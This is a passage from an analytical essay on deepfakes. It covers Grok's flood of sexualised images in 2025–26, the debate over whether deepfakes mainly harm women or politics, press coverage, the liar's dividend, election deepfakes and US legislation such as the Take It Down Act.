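The surveys predate the rise in images that Grok posted on X in the winter of 2025–26. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, The New York Times, analysed 525,000 of the images using one AI model to identify pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. It conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

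The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, gave a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images, including images of men and an estimated 23,000 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days, of which it classed 12,995 as sexualised. It counted sexual poses and any image of a person in underwear or swimwear. The total is not a count of non-consensual images, because it would include a picture of a woman in a bikini that she had asked Grok to make of herself.

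Unlike Deeptrace, these researchers examined the output of a general-purpose tool, not sites devoted to pornography. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) did the same with over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent. Public figures appeared in 6 per cent, and about a third of these were political, so roughly one image in 50 showed a political figure. At least in those weeks, sexualised images far outnumbered images of politicians even though the sample did not come from pornography sites.

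X limited Grok's image-making to paying users on 8 January and announced the following week that it would block requests to show real people in revealing clothing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined the sexualised images Grok still produced after these changes. The researchers collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without them the rate is 2.94 per cent. The researchers could not verify consent in any individual case because they could not tell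 who was typing.

The restrictions probably account for much of the fall from January, but the counts are not directly comparable. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person, whereas the January studies judged images by their appearance. The 3 per cent is a share of all the images Grok made, while Deeptrace's 96 per cent was a share of deepfakes, so both figures could be true.

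About 81 per cent of the people targeted in the confirmed cases looked like women. The AI model classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but when Fontana and colleagues checked how it classed people's public roles, it was right only 52 per cent of the time. Some targets were politicians, and a sexualised image of a politician counts as both a sexual and a political deepfake.

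## How was the argument received, and what have elections since shown?

Prospect's *It's not male politicians who edited deepfake videos target* argues, as Cole did, that deepfakes mainly hurt women. It describes the case of Noelle Martin, an Australian law student with no public profile. When she was 18, somebody put her face into a video that appeared on several pornography sites. The article accepts that deepfakes could cause chaos at an election, but says "the technology is already being used to degrade women" and that this should be a political concern too.

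Academics also made the point. Jacobsen and Simpson (2023), in *The tensions of deepfakes*, quote the media scholar Graham Meikle, who wrote that people had so far mostly used synthetic media to make nonconsensual pornography, while such media were "mostly imagined to be used in politics and news". Their paper has one case study on women's bodies and another on politics. Like Cole in August 2018, they doubt that detection software can solve the problem.

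Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, goes further than Cole. Drawing on several philosophers, Mahr argues that a sexual deepfake humiliates the woman even when every viewer knows it is fake, so deception is not the main wrong. Mahr is less convincing in saying that the DeepNude app's developers made it work only on women because they expected male users. That may be true, but the app's creator gave Cole a different reason.

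### How the press covered deepfakes

Cole based her claim that the press neglected sexual abuse on her own reading of the news. In 2020, Gosse and Burkell, two media researchers at Western University in Canada, examined the coverage more systematically using discourse analysis, a close reading of texts to see how they define a problem. They found that news articles identified four problems with deepfakes: they were too easy to make and spread, created false beliefs, undermined the political process, and were non-consensual sexual content. Journalists did cover the sexual use, then, but they did not emphasise all four problems equally. Mahr cites the study as evidence that coverage often put misinformation and democracy ahead of the abuse of women.

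The order of the news coverage also supports Cole. In *Conjecturing fearful futures*, Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson (2021) searched a news database for English-language articles of at least 500 words that used the term at least three times. Their final sample had 387 stories from January 2018 to July 2019, 58 per cent of them from American outlets. The coverage began with the Reddit videos, then "swiftly turned to political consequences" with Jordan Peele's fake Obama video. It intensified when a House committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, and returned to pornography at the end of that month with DeepNude, an app Cole had just exposed.

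Most of the political stories were about things that had not happened. The Times of London asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike on North Korea, and the Daily Star said the "point of no return" was two years away. With almost no real cases to report, some news organisations made their own deepfakes. Australia's ABC made one of the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, and the Mail on Sunday made one in which the actress Emma Thompson appeared to promote Brexit, which she opposed.

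Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson suggest a reason for this that Cole does not. In their account, convincing deepfakes of politicians threaten journalists' standing as the people who establish what happened, and worrying about these deepfakes gave journalists a chance to explain why the public needed journalism.

The study is weaker evidence that women received little attention, because its focus on civic and journalistic themes was deliberate. According to the study, fabricated pornography came up in many stories throughout the period. *Whose dystopia is it anyway?* (2021), a study of coverage around the world, likewise found journalists describing deepfakes both as a threat to shared reality and as a means of abusing women. Reporters mentioned the abuse fairly often, so "neglect" is too strong a word, but their biggest fears were about politics.

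### Did Cole's own reporting do harm?

Some readers, including the software engineer Kelly Ellis, suggested that Cole's article on DeepNude had made an obscure, harmful app go viral. Dan Bateyko and Muira McCammon described the dispute in the Columbia Journalism Review.

The traffic figures partly support this complaint. DeepNude's website opened on 23 June 2019, only days before the article, and crashed from heavy traffic less than 24 hours after the article appeared. According to the app's makers, the site had 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users that month, and Ajder and colleagues thought most of this activity probably took place in those 24 hours. The makers had a reason to exaggerate, since they put the program up for sale in July for $30,000. They found a buyer, and other people were already circulating copies.

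DeepNude's creator withdrew the app within a day of Cole's article, and GitHub and Discord, which had hosted copies, moved to ban it. Cole had expected the platforms to act because her earlier reporting had helped push Reddit and Twitter into removing such material. Nobody knows how far DeepNude would have spread without her. The article probably brought it more users that week, but also made it harder to distribute openly afterwards.

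The complaint about the sample images is harder to answer. Motherboard published partly censored fake nudes of celebrities who had not consented, to illustrate an article about undressing women without their consent. It removed them and apologised, writing that its reporting had to minimise harm. The pictures were not necessary, as Vox showed by illustrating its own DeepNude story with a drawing. Motherboard was more careful the next time, when Joseph Cox waited for confirmation that GitHub had removed copies of DeepNude before he published a follow-up about them.

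Cole told the Columbia Journalism Review by email that deciding what deserves coverage is "something we do all day, every day". She said journalists have to judge whether a bad actor may be seeking attention and whether a subject is too small to write about. That describes the job reasonably well, but she did not discuss the surge in traffic in the part of her answer that the magazine printed.

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote criticizes Cole's first article on deepfakes for a different reason. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, he lists it among the popular pieces that started a story about the collapse of knowledge. According to that story, deepfakes are unprecedented, they will do terrible damage to people's ability to know things, and only technology can stop them.

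The philosopher Regina Rini gave the most careful argument for the first part of that story. She argued that people speak more truthfully when they know a recording could contradict them. Once anybody can fake a recording, viewers have to trust whoever supplied it, so it no longer provides an independent check on what people say. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always depended on photographers, editors and broadcasters to follow rules about honest recording, and that some of them have always broken those rules. He thinks deepfakes make an imperfect source somewhat worse without changing what kind of source it is.

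Habgood-Coote is right about the tone of Cole's earliest work. Her headline that everyone was "f**ked" and her remark on the radio that video had been the gold standard of truth both suit the apocalyptic story. But the article itself is mostly about consent. By August 2018 she had rejected a technical solution in another headline, for reasons close to Habgood-Coote's, and the two largely agree on the remedy.

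### Harm without a fake

Deepfakes can also damage politics when no fake has been made. For example, people can dismiss authentic recordings as fake, a form of damage that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Such denials become more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes. A count of deepfake videos, such as the one behind the 96 per cent figure, would not include this harm.

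Chesney and Citron's article also discusses sexual exploitation, so it does not overlook women. Citron told Deeptrace that sexual deepfakes can make it hard for women to stay online, keep a job or feel safe.

Deeptrace advised on two cases where suspicion of a deepfake caused political trouble. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had been out of public view for months when his government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked so odd in it that the politician Bruno Moubamba and many people on social media called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video's strangeness as proof that something was wrong with the president. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said Bongo had suffered a stroke.

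A sex tape that appeared in Malaysia in June 2019 allegedly showed a cabinet minister with a rival minister's male aide. Sex between men is illegal there. The aide said the video was real, and police arrested him. The minister's supporters, including the prime minister, called the video a deepfake. International experts found no sign of manipulation in this video either.

The Malaysian case is an example of the liar's dividend only if the tape was authentic, and the experts' failure to find tampering does not prove that it was. In Gabon, the president's critics called the video fake, so nobody was using the claim to escape blame. It is also unclear how much the suspicion contributed to the coup attempt, since the president really was ill and had been missing for months. Still, both videos had political consequences even though they were probably not deepfakes.

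The war in Ukraine provided similar evidence. *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine our Epistemic Trust?* analysed 4,869 tweets from 2022 about deepfakes and the war, and found that much of the misinformation came from people who labelled real footage as deepfakes.

This evidence weakens Cole's 2019 statement that political deepfakes were "just hype", because the idea of deepfakes can do damage even when nobody makes one. But it also gives her another reason to object to the hype. If false denials work better when people fear deepfakes, each alarming story about a deepfake of a president makes the next false denial a little easier to believe.

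### Sexual deepfakes as a political weapon

The Indian journalist Cole mentioned in her Pelosi article was Rana Ayyub. The pornographic video of Ayyub appeared in April 2018, soon after she condemned India's ruling party on international television for supporting the men accused of raping and murdering an eight-year-old Kashmiri girl.

According to Mahr, few people believed the video was real, but it still set off a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats meant to silence her. The attack was therefore political, even though it did not depend on deceiving anybody.

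Women in parliament have had similar experiences. A former Conservative cabinet minister told the BBC that somebody had put her face into explicit videos while she was an MP, and had done the same to women from both main parties (New Statesman, 2025). She called it "deliberately humiliating and violent". *Fake images, Real Effects* (2024), an exploratory study that included interviews with women politicians, treats manipulated images of this kind as violence against women in politics.

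Cases like these, in which one video is both sexual abuse and a political attack, support Cole's argument more than her critics'. The warnings from Washington were about voters believing a forgery. Preparing only for that would not have helped Ayyub, because the harm to her did not depend on people believing the video.

### Elections since 2020

As a warning before the 2020 US election, the advocacy group RepresentUs released deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un announcing the collapse of American democracy. Nobody has shown that a deceptive deepfake changed the result of that election or caused anything like the crisis Senator Rubio had described.

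Better tools were available by 2024, and some people used them to deceive voters. Before New Hampshire's primary that January, thousands of voters received a phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate.

Two reviews suggest that such calls were unusual. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in half of them and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

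Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, analysed 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, sorting them by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered or attacked their subject. Only 11.6 per cent, or about eight, were realistic attacks of the sort senators had feared. Another 10.1 per cent were realistic but flattering. The other 78.3 per cent were obviously unreal, such as pictures of a dead squirrel, famous on Instagram, supporting Donald Trump. People had used the newer tools to make realistic attacks no more often than they had used traditional editing, which fits Cole's argument that political liars do not need deepfakes.

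The samples were small and, like Deeptrace's count, would miss a forgery that fooled everybody or spread only in private. An unrealistic picture may also influence voters. Wack and colleagues point out that a joke can make voters like a candidate more even if they don't believe it.

In the survey for *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 5.7 per cent of people in Britain recalled seeing any of a selection of well-known British political deepfakes, while 15 per cent reported exposure to harmful deepfakes, including pornography, scams and false health information. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers particular examples and the second a broad category. Both may be too low, since people who took a deepfake for real footage would not report having seen one.

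By 2025 campaigns and officials were openly using deepfakes. Wack and colleagues report that Andrew Cuomo's team released a realistic deepfake attacking Zohran Mamdani, Cuomo's rival for mayor of New York, and that the White House shared images of Trump as Superman and a Jedi. In Canada, the researcher Aengus Bridgman warned before the April 2025 election of a surge in fake political content on social media, much of it meant to make money. According to McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on the Rise of Deepfake Scams and Political Disinformation* (2025), many of the fakes impersonated trusted news brands and politicians, including Mark Carney, to promote scams and misinformation.

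AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) concludes that political deepfakes turned out to be more complicated than many experts expected, with uses far beyond disinformation, but that they remain a threat. That seems fair. The 2018 forecast that one convincing video would swing an election or start a war has not come true so far. But most of the evidence comes from 2024 or earlier, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

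### The law

California's two 2019 laws covered both sexual and political deepfakes. Laws on political deepfakes have since had more trouble in court because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including satire. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two later California laws on election deepfakes.

Congress acted on sexual images with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether authentic or made with AI, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do not. Unlike Senator Sasse's 2018 bill, the law covers sexual images and does not mention elections.

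Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty to remove images began only on 19 May 2026. It was not yet in force in January, when Grok was producing millions of sexualised images and, as Mahr notes, officials in France and India announced investigations. The act might not have covered many of those images anyway, because it applies to nudity and sexual conduct, and a large number showed women in underwear or swimwear.
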